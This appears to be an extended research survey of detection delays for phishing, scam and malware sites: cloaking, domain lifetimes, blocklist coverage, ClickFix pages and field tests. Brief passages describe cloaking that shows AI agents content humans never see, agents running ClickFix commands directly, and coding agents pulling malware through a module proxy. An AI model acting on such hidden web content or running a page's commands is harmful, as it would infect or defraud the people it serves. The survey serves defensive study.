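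These figures include pages that failed to load for any reason, not just because of cloaking. Only 39% of the unreadable cases involved cloaking or a deceptive redirect. Another 38% were inaccessible or blocked the scanner, and some of those pages may have been offline at the time of the scan. The remaining cases returned content with no clear sign of phishing. The 77% is therefore best read as the share of pages on which a scanner would have been little help, whatever the cause.

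A filter that detects security scanners could also detect AI agents and show them content that no human visitor sees. A person who checked the page by hand would then find nothing to report.

### Getting past the disguise, or working around it

Defenders have tried to make their crawlers act more like victims. *PhishParrot* uses a language model to adapt how the crawler visits a suspicious site, then passes the page to an ordinary phishing detector. PhishDecloaker, built by Teoh and colleagues, looks for CAPTCHAs and interacts with them. In a field study on live web pages, 85% of the pages it flagged had a CAPTCHA, and it found an estimated 92% of the pages that had one. *TraceScope* (2026) goes through a page as a human investigator would, including any checks a visitor must pass to reach the content. It costs far less than a human investigator but more than a simple scan, so it runs only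 when something else, such as a user's report, points to the page. This could shorten the time between report and verdict, but it can't make the report arrive sooner.

Another option is to examine the page in the visitor's own browser, which displays what the victim sees. *PhishLang* (2024) is a detector that can run entirely on the user's device. Its developers checked the main blocklists for about 26,000 sites it had flagged as phishing, and reported all of them. The blocklists' detection rates improved significantly after the reports, especially for evasive sites, which suggests that blocklist operators could often recognise these sites once they were reported. However, the developers estimated that up to 3% of the reported sites, or nearly 800, were harmless.

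Chiba and colleagues don't try to see the page at all. Criminals often launch many phishing sites together and reuse servers, certificates or naming patterns, so one known address may lead to the rest. Their system, PhishLumos, runs several language-model agents under a supervising one:

1. An agent looks up past scans of the suspicious address. If these show no usable content, or a suspicious redirect, the supervisor turns to the infrastructure behind the site.
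2. Other agents look for domains that share its server, its type of certificate or its pattern of registration.
3. If enough of these clues agree, the system describes the campaign and proposes several rules that would match its sites.
4. It tries each rule on a sample of real scan records, throws out those that match too broadly, and keeps the best.

The system treats an unreadable page only as a reason to investigate, not as proof of phishing. The finished rules are simple patterns that an email filter or web proxy can apply without a language model. Producing them took about a minute and 25 cents for each starting address.

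The rules matched every known address in the median campaign, and 93% on average. When scanners couldn't read the pages, PhishLumos recognised all 85 campaigns, while a language-model detector that depends on page content recognised 34%. PhishLumos wrongly flagged about one in 1,000 harmless sites. In 2009, Google's engineers wanted a much lower rate, though a test on 1,000 sites is too small to measure a rate that low well.

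According to the paper, the system identified campaigns a median of 192.8 hours, or eight days, before JPCERT/CC's analysts verified them. This lead must be a reconstruction from historical records, because the language model that ran the agents dates from April 2025 and the last of the phishing addresses from March 2025. Some of the published rules cover periods of several months, so the system may have used scans that didn't yet exist when a defender would have needed the rule. A browser's blocklist might also have included some of the pages before the analysts verified them, so the lead over Safe Browsing could be much shorter.

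PhishLumos also found 77,391 addresses that were not in the original data. Chiba and colleagues checked them on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from about 90 security engines. At least one engine had flagged 80.5% of them, though a single flag is weak evidence that a site is malicious. No engine had flagged the other 15,070, which the researchers take as a sign of how sophisticated those sites were. Some may be phishing pages that every engine missed, but others could be harmless sites that happened to match a rule. A check against a list of top-ranking websites found no false positives, but it wouldn't have revealed a mistake about a small business that shares a server with criminals.

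Even if the method works as well as the paper reports, it relies on malicious pages being part of a campaign. It would be well suited to detecting a fake shop that belongs to a chain of a hundred on the same servers. There would be little evidence for it to use if the attack were a single page on its own domain and server, and the researchers say the method is not meant to detect isolated attacks.

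### Who measures the delay now

Researchers discovered the fault in the mobile browsers and PayPal's crawler failure because they happened to be running experiments. *PhishTime* therefore proposed permanent monitoring to APWG, and by 2022 Doupé said the *PhishFarm* system was being transferred to APWG.

APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* describes a plan to track every phishing address that APWG members report to its data exchange. APWG would record how long browsers took to block each address, if they ever did, and when the site went offline. Timing would start when the report arrived, or at the time of discovery if the reporter supplied it, so the figures would still leave out victims who visited before anyone noticed the page. APWG adds that its engineers and members see that a significant proportion of the addresses reported by experts never reach a browser's blocklist.

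The announcement is undated, describes the monitoring in the future tense and gives no results. There is no sign that anyone was regularly publishing measurements of blocklist delays at the end of 2026. The evidence still comes from separate studies that used different pages and starting times, and from one-off tests of coverage, such as the October 2026 test of four protection systems on 4,042 new scam sites.

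## Domains that live for minutes and domains that lie unused for months

When *PhishTime* reported undisguised test pages to Google, a listing typically took about an hour. Other studies give delays of weeks or months. Much of the difference arises because they start the clock when someone registers the domain, which can be long before there is a page to detect. A criminal's domain typically goes through six stages:

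1. The criminal buys the name from a registrar, a company that sells domains. The registrar records it with the registry, the organisation that runs an ending such as .com.
2. The registry adds the name to its zone file, the list of working domains under that ending.
3. The criminal obtains a certificate, which a site needs for encrypted connections. The companies that issue certificates publish them in open logs, so anyone watching the logs can learn that the domain exists.
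4. The criminal puts up a page and starts sending people to it.
5. A blocklist operator finds the page and lists either the page or the whole domain.
6. The registrar or registry suspends or deletes the domain, or the criminal lets it expire.

The second and third stages can finish within an hour. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) found that the .com and .net registries updated their zone files about once a minute, and others every 15 to 30 minutes. It detected 6.8 million new domains from certificate logs over three months, half of them within 45 minutes of registration. The fourth stage has no usual timing, since a page may go up within an hour or the domain may sit unused for most of a year.

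### What the 277-day delay measures

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* covers 690,502 phishing domains from seven lists, collected between July 2021 and October 2024. Most came from APWG's list. On average, a domain reached that list 277.3 days after its registration, and the median was 42.4 days. (Another passage gives the overall average as 286.2 days.)

The researchers measured the delay from a domain's registration until a blocklist included it. For 62% of the domains, they took the starting date from the official registration record. For another 14%, that date was missing, so they used the domain's earliest trace in zone files, certificate logs or records of past lookups. They didn't measure when a phishing page first appeared, so the delay combines the time a domain lay unused with the time its page was live and unlisted. It corresponds to the 21 days in the example of the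 fake boot shop.

A domain with no page on it can't deceive anyone, so the study overstates the danger when it describes this delay as a window in which attackers can operate freely.

Hacked sites distort the average even more. Suppose a blocklist adds nine domains one day after they are registered, and adds a tenth, which is ten years old, on the day a criminal hacks it. The average delay from registration is then about a year, even though the blocklist added every domain within a day of its registration or hacking. For the domains that the study classes as maliciously registered, the median delay was 16.3 days and the average was 206.4. For those it classes as hacked, the median was 86 days and the average was 332.1.

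A short delay between registration and listing is more informative than a long one. Half of the domains imitating the Russian retailer Ozon were on a list within 1.3 days of registration, and half of those imitating the US Postal Service within 1.4 days, so those domains can't have been unused or undetected for longer than that. The median for domains imitating Microsoft was 440.4 days, which could reflect slow detection, long disuse, old hacked sites or any mixture of them.

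Other evidence suggests that many malicious domains are old by the time anyone notices them. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that first appeared on VirusTotal between January and May 2026 and that at least five of its engines flagged. The domains it classified as belonging to attackers had a median age of 60 days when they first appeared. About 7% were at most a day old and 30% at most a week old, while 10% were older than 403 days. Age was measured at a domain's first appearance on VirusTotal, so the engines may have flagged some of these domains when they were even older.

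Criminals sometimes leave a domain unused on purpose, because reputation systems trust young domains less. Rose and Aaron (2026), of the domain-market research firm Interisle, found in *Submission of Interisle research report* that 2.32 million domains created in 2024 were first added to blocklists between June and December 2025, when all were at least five months old. Some of these domains may have been active but unnoticed, and criminals may have hacked others, so not all were necessarily left unused on purpose.

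This limits how well a simple age rule can work. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, treating domains up to a week old as suspicious would have caught only 30% of the attackers' domains when they first appeared. Catching 90% would have required a threshold of 403 days, which would also have put every honest business that had opened in the past year under suspicion.

### Delays between lists, and after listing

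A domain on one list may still be missing from another. The registration study measured how long six other lists took to include domains that APWG had already listed:

| List | Median delay after APWG | Average delay after APWG |
|---|---|---|
| PhishStats | 2.3 days | 141.9 days |
| Malware-filter | 3.7 days | 255.6 days |
| OpenPhish | 4.1 days | 257.9 days |
| PhishTank | 4.4 days | 167.7 days |
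| Phishing.Database | 64.4 days | 388.5 days |
| phishunt.io | 930.8 days | 676.1 days |

The data only weakly support the study's conclusion that APWG consistently detects phishing domains first, because the researchers collected APWG's list from July 2021 but the others only from 31 May 2024. If APWG and phishunt.io both listed a domain in early 2022, and it was still in phishunt.io's feed in June 2024, the comparison could show a delay of more than two years where there was none. The medians of two to four days are more believable, though the same problem may have inflated them.

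Domains remained in their registry's zone file for another 11.5 days on average after being listed. Names that closely resembled a brand's, such as misspellings, lasted 23 days. The phishing page itself had often gone by then, judging by the short lifetimes Lee and colleagues measured. A person or agent whose software doesn't check a blocklist could still reach any page that remained.

### Domains deleted within a day

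Some domains disappear so quickly that researchers relying on public records never learn of them. ICANN, which oversees domain names, coordinates access to copies of many zone files, but these are daily snapshots. If the snapshots are taken at midnight, a domain that a criminal registers at 1:00 and the registrar deletes at 20:00 the same day won't appear in any of them.

Sommese and colleagues looked for these domains between November 2023 and January 2024. They took new names from the certificate logs, dropped any already in the latest snapshot, and looked up the registration record of each remaining name. For the next 48 hours, they checked the registry's servers every ten minutes to see whether each domain still existed. About 68,000 names, or 1% of the new domains they found through certificates, never appeared in any snapshot.

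The researchers confirmed that 42,358 of the 68,000 names were new domains deleted within a day, more than half of them within six hours. Registration lookups failed for about a third of the 68,000, and nearly all of those names had existed previously. Some were probably old, expired domains that still received certificates, because the rules let a company issue one without rechecking that a domain it validated earlier still exists.

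The team checked ten blocklists every day until the end of April 2024. Together, the blocklists included 5% of the confirmed domains, and 94% of those were added only after they had been deleted. Among blocklisted domains that survived long enough to appear in a snapshot but were removed before February, only 5% were blocklisted after deletion.

Some of the domains missing from the blocklists may never have hosted a page, so the low coverage doesn't mean that thousands of active phishing pages escaped the lists. Two large registrars told the researchers that, with few exceptions, they delete a domain this early because of abuse, a suspended account or credit card fraud. A registrar may cancel a purchase made with a stolen card before any page exists. The protection then comes from the registrar, and a blocklist has nothing to find.

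The true number of such domains is certainly higher than 42,358, because the method misses any domain without a certificate. The records of the registry for .nl, the Dutch ending, showed 334 domains that the snapshots missed over the same three months, and the method had found 99 of them. Commercial data help only partly. Sommese and colleagues compared their feed with a paid one from DomainTools on one day in May 2024. Together, the two feeds contained 855 domains that the snapshots would miss, but only a third were in both.

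A registry could close the gap by publishing each change as it happens, a service called rapid zone updates. Verisign, which runs .com and .net, applied to ICANN in 2007 to offer changes every five minutes. It later provided the service, but withdrew it over concerns that spammers were abusing the data, since attackers could learn of a new domain before its owner had finished protecting it. Sommese and colleagues want registries to revive the service for vetted users such as security researchers and the police, and have made their own feed public in the meantime.

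*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) found that 2.7% of certificates for new domains remained valid after the domain had expired or changed hands. The issuing companies had revoked only 4.3% of these certificates, and servers were still using more than 192,000 of them months after the domains were deleted. A valid certificate is therefore poor evidence that a domain still belongs to whoever obtained the certificate.

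### Sites that exist for less than ten minutes

Google has cited a much shorter lifetime, in three different wordings, to explain why Chrome needed real-time checks. In 2023 it said that 60% of phishing domains last only ten minutes, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome is giving all users a major security boost*. Google's March 2024 announcement says that the majority of unsafe sites exist for less than ten minutes. In *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome*, a post from the same month, Google product managers Li and Bawa (2024) say that "the average malicious site" exists for less than ten minutes.

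These are different claims. If nine sites last five minutes each and a tenth lasts ten days, most exist for less than ten minutes, but the average lifetime is about 24 hours. Li and Bawa may have meant "typical" by "average". None of the announcements gives a method, a sample or a definition of when a site stops existing, which could be when the page goes offline, when visits stop, or when the criminal moves the page to another address.

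Google's 2023 wording is hard to accept if "domain" means a registered name, so Google more likely meant individual sites or web addresses. Sommese and colleagues found that only about 1% of new domains disappeared between snapshots, and many of those lasted for hours. This evidence isn't conclusive, because phishing domains are a small part of all new domains and the method misses many short-lived ones. But the registration study also found that phishing domains stayed in the zone files for days after they were listed.

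One site can have many addresses, and these may last for much less time than the site does. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) explains that criminals may advertise a single phishing site through thousands of customised addresses, which is why APWG counts sites instead. Suppose a criminal registers a domain, leaves it unused for 40 days and then runs a phishing site on it for two days. The site has a thousand addresses, each working for eight minutes. A blocklist adds the domain as the site closes, and the registrar deletes the domain 12 days later.

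| What a study counts | How long it exists |
|---|---|
| An address | 8 minutes |
| The site | 2 days |
| The domain | 54 days |

A company that counted addresses could correctly report that all of them existed for less than ten minutes, even if a researcher who measured from registration found a detection delay of 42 days. Google's figure and the registration study's median can both be true for the same reason.

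Lee and colleagues also counted addresses, and measured a median lifetime of 5.46 hours. That doesn't contradict Google's figure either, because they started timing when APWG published an address, and an address that works for eight minutes will rarely still be online by then. Chrome users visit addresses that never reach a public feed, so Google can see them. But Google hasn't published its method, so nobody outside the company can check the ten-minute figure.

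If the figure does describe addresses, a blocklist's usefulness depends greatly on whether it lists single addresses or whole domains. In the example, listing each address separately would be nearly useless, since most would have stopped working before the verdict arrived. Listing the whole domain on the first day would have covered every later address, because Chrome also checks shorter versions of an address.

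### Hacked sites

Blocklisting a whole domain is harder when it belongs to someone other than the attacker. Suppose a bakery registered its domain in 2012 and a criminal breaks into its website tonight to add a phishing page. The domain is 14 years old and has a legitimate history, so its age would count in the page's favour. The malicious page may be only minutes old, but the registration record would not show that.

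Estimates of how common this is vary widely:

| Source | Domains studied | Share classed as hacked |
|---|---|---|
| *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* | Phishing, 2021–2024 | 34% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | Phishing, May 2025 to April 2026 | 26% |
| Cybercrime Information Center | Phishing, May to July 2026 | 19% |
| Mashood and Nabeel | All malicious, January to May 2026 | 11% |

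The two middle rows are calculated from the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* tables, which use Interisle's data. For example, Interisle classified 2.3 million of the 3.1 million phishing domains in the year to April 2026 as registered by the criminals themselves.

None of the sources confirmed directly that each site counted as hacked had been broken into. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) explains that Interisle counts a phishing domain as hacked whenever it can't show that the registration was malicious. The registration study similarly looked for brand names, near-copies of brand names, random-looking names and bulk purchases, and treated all other domains as hacked. If a criminal registered a single domain with an ordinary English name, the study would have wrongly counted it as hacked.

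Researchers also use a domain's age to decide whether it was registered by criminals or hacked. Interisle treats any domain that reaches a blocklist within 90 days of registration as malicious, reasoning that such a domain is usually too new to have been hacked. Mashood and Nabeel class a domain as hacked if it was at least three years old when VirusTotal first saw it, and this rule alone accounts for 97% of their hacked group. The data therefore can't be used to test independently how well age separates the two kinds of domain.

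Interisle's 90-day rule casts doubt on the registration study's hacked share of 34%. The domains the study counted as hacked had a median age of 86 days when listed, so Interisle would have classed more than half of them as malicious. If the domains with known dates are typical, applying the rule would reduce the hacked share to about 17%.

Even a small share of domains can account for many victims, as *Sunrise to Sunset* showed with large campaigns on legitimate sites' domains. Removing such a page also takes more care. Rose and Aaron point out that suspending a hacked domain would cut off its owner's website and email, so the hosting company and the owner have to remove the page and secure the account instead.

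### Pages on shared platforms

A criminal can also avoid buying a domain by opening an account with a free or cheap hosting service, which typically provides a subdomain of its own address. In the Cybercrime Information Center's data, 432,990 of the 4.25 million phishing attacks in the year to April 2026 (10.2%) used such a subdomain. That number had more than doubled in a year, but the share barely changed because phishing attacks overall had also more than doubled. The share was 7.1% between May and July 2026. These are shares of attacks, so they can't be added to the shares of hacked domains above.

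Studies that count domains can miss this kind of phishing almost entirely. In its domain totals, Interisle counts a platform once, no matter how many malicious pages it hosts. The registration study removed popular platforms before sorting domains into malicious and hacked.

Registration data are of little use for pages on free hosting services, because the registration date shows when the provider registered its domain, not when the criminal opened an account. *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset for phishing research, leaves these pages out of its comparisons of registration records, server locations and network addresses, because this information often describes the hosting provider. It keeps evidence specific to the page, such as its code, appearance and address structure.

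The provider's reputation can also help the criminal. Strutt and Piscitello note that companies often trust every address under a platform's domain, such as pages.dev, and that visitors may trust the provider's valid certificate. Some platforms also offer AI tools that can produce close copies of a brand's pages. A blocklist operator can't list a platform's whole domain without blocking its honest customers, so it has to find and list each malicious subdomain separately.

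## How long malware pages and files go undetected

A phishing page harms visitors when they type in a password or pay. Malware usually also involves a file, which may be on a different server from the page that offers it. Suppose the fake boot shop starts offering malware disguised as an app that measures customers' feet. The download page goes live at 9:00 on a Monday and links to a file on a free hosting service.

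| Event | Time | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus programs start to recognise the file | Monday, 17:00 | 8 hours |
| A blocklist adds the download page | Thursday, 9:00 | 3 days |
| The hosting service deletes the file | Next Monday, 9:00 | 7 days |

An agent that opened the page on Tuesday would have had no warning from the blocklist, but an antivirus program on the same computer would have recognised the file. On Friday the browser would have blocked the page, though anyone with a direct link to the file could probably still have downloaded it.

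Each delay can also start again without the others. If the owner copies the page to a new domain, the new address isn't on any blocklist, even though antivirus programs already detect the file. If the owner puts a new version of the app at the old address, the blocklist still covers that address, but scanners can't match the file by its hash, because any change to a file changes its hash. Scanners also look for familiar code and behaviour, so they may still detect the new version.

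Criminals make both kinds of change. *From Cracks to Crooks* (2025), a study of malware advertised as free software in YouTube videos, found that operators changed the download address, recompiled the malware or moved it to another host. *Waves of Malice* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2019) found that malicious files changed quickly, but 75% of the networks delivering them stayed active for more than six weeks and 26% for a year. Blocking such a network can therefore still be useful long after the first file has gone.

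Large numbers of addresses seem to make detection harder. Almashor, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) reported in *Characterizing Malicious URL Campaigns* that detection rates fell to 13.27% for campaigns with more than 100 addresses. Mashood and Nabeel found that 78% of attackers' domains belonged to a batch of at least five with the same registrar and registration date. This probably overstates how many were bought together, because a big registrar could easily sell five domains to unrelated criminals in one day. But the largest batch contained 2,168 domains, which is harder to explain by chance.

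### How long Google took to list malware links

In *Catch Me (On Time) If You Can*, Bell, Paterson and Cavallaro (2019) measured how long malware addresses stay unlisted, using 182 million tweets containing links that they collected in October and November 2017. They followed each link through any redirects, checked the most recent links against Google Safe Browsing every ten minutes, and counted the time from the first tweet they had seen to Google's listing.

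The median delay for malware links was about 11 days in October and 8.5 days in November. Google generally listed phishing and other deceptive pages sooner. Bell and colleagues suggested that Google might need more certainty before listing a site as malware, because it has to establish that the site harms or tries to harm computers.

The researchers conclude that Google listed most phishing and malware links within six hours, but that can't be true of malware if the medians are over a week. The six-hour result seems to come from the deceptive pages, and for October it appears only after the researchers removed seven domains that supplied 76% of the links.

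A few domains dominated the malware results too. In October, two domains supplied 380 of the 718 malware links. The median delay was about 19.5 days for one and just over zero for the other, so the overall median depends heavily on how Google handled those two domains.

The medians include links that Google had already listed when someone first tweeted them, which count as negative delays. For links not yet listed, the typical wait was therefore longer than 11 or 8.5 days. The medians also cover only links that Google listed within a month before or after the first tweet. This excludes slightly more than half of the malware links that were on Google's list at some point in the experiment, as well as all links that Google never listed. However, some measured delays may be too long, because criminals may have hacked a legitimate site only after someone tweeted a link to it.

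Some of the tweets used Bitly, a link-shortening service that publishes click counts. The Bitly links that led to malware received about 256,000 clicks, but the count doesn't separate clicks before Google's listing from those after it.

In 2010, Grier and colleagues found that Google took an average of 24.9 days to list malware links that weren't already listed when tweeted. When Bell and colleagues repeated the calculation, they got 18 days for October 2017 and 15 for November. Google may have become faster, but the two studies sampled Twitter differently, and Bell's team couldn't reproduce the earlier method exactly.

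A more recent comparison suggests that Google Safe Browsing still takes weeks to list some malicious domains. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a classifier that predicts which domains are malicious based on the poor reputation of their hosting infrastructure. Its developers looked up 1,000 randomly chosen predicted domains in Safe Browsing and repeated the experiment on six different days. On average, Google had marked about 18% on the first day of each experiment and roughly another 12% within two months.

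The other 70% are hard to interpret because Google may have missed them, or the classifier may have been wrong about some. The domains Google listed are more informative, since both systems judged them malicious. About 60% of those were on Google's list on the first day, and the rest took up to two months to appear. However, the sample isn't limited to malware.

### Threat lists that barely overlap

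A page missing from Google's list may be on another list. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025) compared three public lists of malicious domains: a phishing and scam list from Open Threat Exchange, a general threat list from HaGeZi, and a malware list from Toulouse Capitole University. The HaGeZi and Toulouse lists shared 55,451 domains, but only 665 were on all three lists.

The researchers then checked the lists against a week of real traffic from June 2025, in which users of a research network looked up 1.79 million different names. They counted 3,140 of these names on at least one list, only 30 on two, and none on all three. Some of the difference is to be expected, because a phishing list and a malware list have different purposes. But even the HaGeZi and Toulouse lists overlapped little. Of the 236 names that matched the Toulouse list, only 27 were also on HaGeZi's.

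Because the lists overlap so little, checking several should catch more malicious pages than checking one, though each list also adds its own false positives. The low overlap also affects measurements of delay, since a domain can appear on one list after a day and never appear on another.

### One flag or ten

Antivirus engines also disagree, and their verdicts on a single file change over time. An engine may start to flag a file after its maker has analysed a copy, released an update or learned of another company's verdict. It may stop flagging the file if the maker decides that the first verdict was a mistake. Suppose someone uploads the boot shop's app to VirusTotal, and the number of engines flagging it rises as follows:

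| Time since upload | Engines flagging the file |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 |
| 6 hours | 3 |
| 2 days | 5 |
| 6 days | 10 |

The time to detection is one hour if a study requires one flag, two days if it requires five, and six days if it requires ten. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lengthens the delay for each file. It also excludes files that never collect enough flags, so the median delay for the remaining files could fall.

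Mashood and Nabeel used their threshold of five flags, which they describe as common practice, to choose which domains to study, not to measure how long detection took.

Engines can also scan only what they receive. *MANTIS* attributes VirusTotal's delays partly to its reliance on submissions, so a file sent to a single target could go unflagged because nobody uploaded it.

Data in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) suggested that domains attackers had taken over through abandoned cloud resources took at least two years to be widely blocklisted. This is an extreme case. The researchers counted from the earliest certificate they could find for each domain, which may be older than the takeover. They also found almost no malware on the sites, many of which promoted gambling, so security companies had less reason to flag them.

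### What a 2026 antivirus test measures

Independent product tests come closer to what users experience, but they measure how many threats a product stops, not how long detection takes. The *Factsheet Real-World Protection Test* (2026), from the Austrian testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, reports how 20 consumer products performed against 200 live malicious addresses in February and March 2026. Some addresses exploited flaws in the computer's software, and others led directly to malware.

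The factsheet doesn't give the age of the samples. The testers dropped sites that disappeared during the test, which would tend to exclude the shortest-lived ones. They then removed cases that every product had caught, starting with the oldest, until 100 remained for each month. This made the sample fresher and harder, so the scores aren't detection rates for malware pages in general. A product that scored 95% on this sample would probably have scored higher on the original set.

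In AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026), seven products, including Microsoft's, earned the top award. The products could use all their protection features, so one that failed to block a malicious address could still succeed by stopping the file when it ran. An AI agent on a company's server may have only an address check, and a good result in this test would be little evidence of how well that check works alone.

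### How long hosts take to remove malware

*From Signup to Takedown* (2026) tested how free hosting services deal with malicious files. The researchers identified 36 services where anyone could easily publish files, put 57 representative malicious files on 17 providers and monitored them for 37 days. The hosts removed only 21% of the files without a report, and 30% were still available after repeated reports. If both percentages refer to the same set of files, about half came down only after a report.

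These files had no victims to report them, so some real ones may be removed sooner. The average removal time calculated from this experiment would still be too low, because nobody knows how long the surviving 30% would have lasted.

URLhaus, a database of malware addresses, provides an older figure. Its operator, abuse.ch (2019), credited the project with taking down almost 100,000 malware sites in its first ten months. Security Affairs, a news site, reported that malware sites had stayed active for an average of 8 days and 10 hours. That average can't be assumed to hold today, and abuse.ch's *Statistics* page currently shows only a notice that the statistics are unavailable.

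How long malicious content stays online also depends on the type of host. In *Web of Shadows*, Allegretta, Siracusano and colleagues (2025) repeatedly tried to download content from 33,876 recently reported malicious addresses and found that it lasted longer on legitimate internet services than on malicious domains. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) found that PDF files that criminals had uploaded to other people's servers to attract clicks stayed online for about five months on average. This figure excludes files that were already offline when the researchers first checked, so the average for all such files must have been shorter.

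Some studies of removal start timing only when an address reaches a blocklist. If a malware page stays unlisted for a month and its host removes it a day after listing, its recorded lifetime is one day. The accuracy of recorded lifetimes also depends on how often a study checks each address. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) checked several times in the first two days and then once a week, so lifetimes longer than two days could be off by up to a week. *INFERMAL* (2025) reduced this uncertainty by checking every 12 hours after the second day.

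Copies of malware may remain available elsewhere after a successful takedown. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) examined malicious modules, or packages of reusable code, for the Go programming language. Programmers often download Go modules through a proxy, a server that keeps its own copies. The study found that the proxy could still supply malicious modules after the originals had disappeared from GitHub, and that at least 1,577 malicious items had reached the proxy before they disappeared. A coding agent that installs modules through the proxy could therefore receive malware whose original page no longer exists.

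### Pages that ask visitors to run a command

In a technique that security companies call ClickFix, a malware page shows a fake error message, software update or human-verification check, and tells visitors to copy a command and run it on their own computers. The command then fetches the malware, so the page offers no file to download. NCSC's *Week 8* (2026), a bulletin from Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, describes a rise in reports of ClickFix and explains that it gets past technical defences because victims start the infection themselves.

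A file scanner has nothing to examine when such a page opens, and may have little to examine later. Microsoft (2025) found that the final malware often runs in the computer's memory and seldom reaches the disk as a program file. Security software may still detect the malware by its behavior, but only after it has started running.

Recognising the page is therefore the best chance to prevent the infection, but the page may also be hidden from scanners. Microsoft (2026) tracked more than 250 domains in a campaign that installed infostealers on Macs. At first, a simple scanner could read the command on the pages. Later, the same infrastructure showed it mainly to visitors who seemed to be using a real Mac. Simple crawlers got what looked like an empty page, and more capable ones got a harmless decoy. Microsoft warns that a harmless result doesn't mean such a domain is safe, and recommends blocking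 the campaign's servers in preference to the disposable domains in front of them.

ReversingLabs, a security company, searched its collection of 4,000 ClickFix samples with a rule based on how pages are built. It found 123 confirmed malicious pages that no antivirus engine had flagged, including some first seen within the previous 48 hours. They make up about 3% of the collection, but this isn't the rate at which engines miss such pages, because the rule may not have matched them all and the collection can't include pages that nobody has found.

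Since version 26.4, Apple's macOS has warned users when they try to paste a potentially malicious command into Terminal, the program for typing commands. This defence doesn't depend on detecting the malicious page. The warning lists chat agents among the common sources of such instructions. The warning may not help if an agent runs the command itself, because the agent may never paste anything into Terminal.

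## Four protection systems against 4,042 new scam sites in October 2026

Most of the measurements so far don't cover the fake boot shop, at least before it began offering malware, because it imitates nobody. *ReDence*, a field study from October 2026, covers hundreds of shops like it. Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used protection systems on 4,042 newly found scam sites. At the first check, 27.5% of the sites were blocked by at least one of the four systems.

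### How the researchers found the sites

ReDence is also the name of the team's detector, which investigates a site much as a suspicious customer might. It uses two small AI models, one to plan the investigation and interpret the findings, and the other to make quick choices, such as which link to click. It can fill in forms with invented details and look up a company's claims elsewhere on the web. In tests, a typical investigation took 44 seconds.

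One site ReDence examined offered a free backpack in the name of an American sports retailer. The retailer's name appeared only in a logo image, so a program that read just the text couldn't tell which company the site was imitating. ReDence recognised the logo. It also found that the names of supposed past winners linked to nothing, and that the site's countdown restarted after running out. It then completed the site's survey and reached a form that asked for card details to claim the free prize.

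The field study went as follows:

1. From 1 to 28 October, the team took 21.7 million domains from a live feed of the public certificate logs.
2. It dropped parked domains and those that didn't respond, after rechecking the latter for up to seven days. This left 552,809 live sites.
3. ReDence investigated all of them and flagged 4,054.
4. The researchers examined the flagged sites by hand and confirmed 4,042 as scams.

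They also looked at 2,000 randomly chosen sites that ReDence had judged harmless and found one scam. If that rate held for all the sites it judged harmless, ReDence missed about 270 scams. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single case, and the true number could be under ten or as high as 1,500.

Twelve wrong flags is surprisingly low. In an earlier test, ReDence wrongly flagged 47 of 1,500 harmless sites, and the same rate on the live feed would have produced about 17,000 wrong flags. The researchers had chosen those 1,500 sites because they offered the same kinds of products and services as the scams, so the live feed was probably easier to classify. But the researchers say little about how they confirmed the flagged sites. If some were honest new businesses, the protection systems were right not to block them, and their real coverage was higher than reported.

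### Coverage at the first check and a week later

As soon as ReDence identified a scam site, automated browsers began visiting it and kept returning for seven days or until a warning appeared. Chrome ran with Enhanced Protection, which is opt-in, so most Chrome users would have had weaker protection. Edge used SmartScreen, and the other two systems were the browser extensions Malwarebytes Browser Guard and Norton Safe Web. The team also reported every site immediately to all four services and to the site's hosting provider.

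| Outcome | First check | After seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing blocked the site | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen blocked the site | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard blocked the site | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web blocked the site | 20.1% | 46.1% |
| The site was unavailable | 17.7% | 41.3% |

The four systems agreed with each other much more than the public threat lists described earlier did. On average, between two and three of the four systems blocked each site that at least one of them blocked. Running all four together would therefore have helped less than one might expect from their separate scores.

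### Password theft and other scams

Of the 4,042 sites, 934 tried to steal passwords or other login details. At the first check, 61.2% of these were blocked by at least one system, compared with 17.4% of the other 3,108. Google alone blocked 44.1% of the login-stealing sites and 7.9% of the others. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The login-stealing sites were also more often already offline (34.8%, compared with 12.6% of the others).

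Five of the study's 17 categories contained most of the password-stealing sites. The table gives Google's results for these categories, with the share of password-stealing sites calculated from the paper's counts.

| Category | Sites that steal passwords | Blocked at first check | Blocked after seven days | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card company impersonation | 75% | 44.1% | 69.8% | 29.5 hours |
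| Tech support | 68% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 43.2 hours |
| Government agency impersonation | 62% | 27.6% | 44.7% | 52.8 hours |
| Investment | 16% | 13.3% | 29.0% | 77.6 hours |
| Online purchase | 14% | 12.5% | 26.7% | 95.8 hours |

In categories with more password theft, Google blocked more of the sites and added the rest sooner. Password theft may not be the only cause, because the top three categories also rely heavily on impersonating a known organisation. The boot shop belongs in the bottom row.

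Fake shops are hard to recognise because they can look exactly like honest ones. A copied bank login can be recognised by its wrong domain, but a fake shop may do nothing fraudulent until after the customer has paid. ReDence also had trouble telling fake shops from honest ones. In the earlier test, 14 of the 47 sites it wrongly flagged were new online retailers with few reviews and little business history. Google's tools were also developed mainly around phishing, and Chrome's models had already failed on pages without a login form.

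The team reported every site, so the study also gives some idea of what happens after somebody finds a scam. During the following week, Google began blocking 46% of the bank impersonation sites it hadn't blocked at first, but only 16% of the fake shops. In *PhishTime*, by contrast, a report was usually enough to get an undisguised phishing page blocklisted in about an hour.

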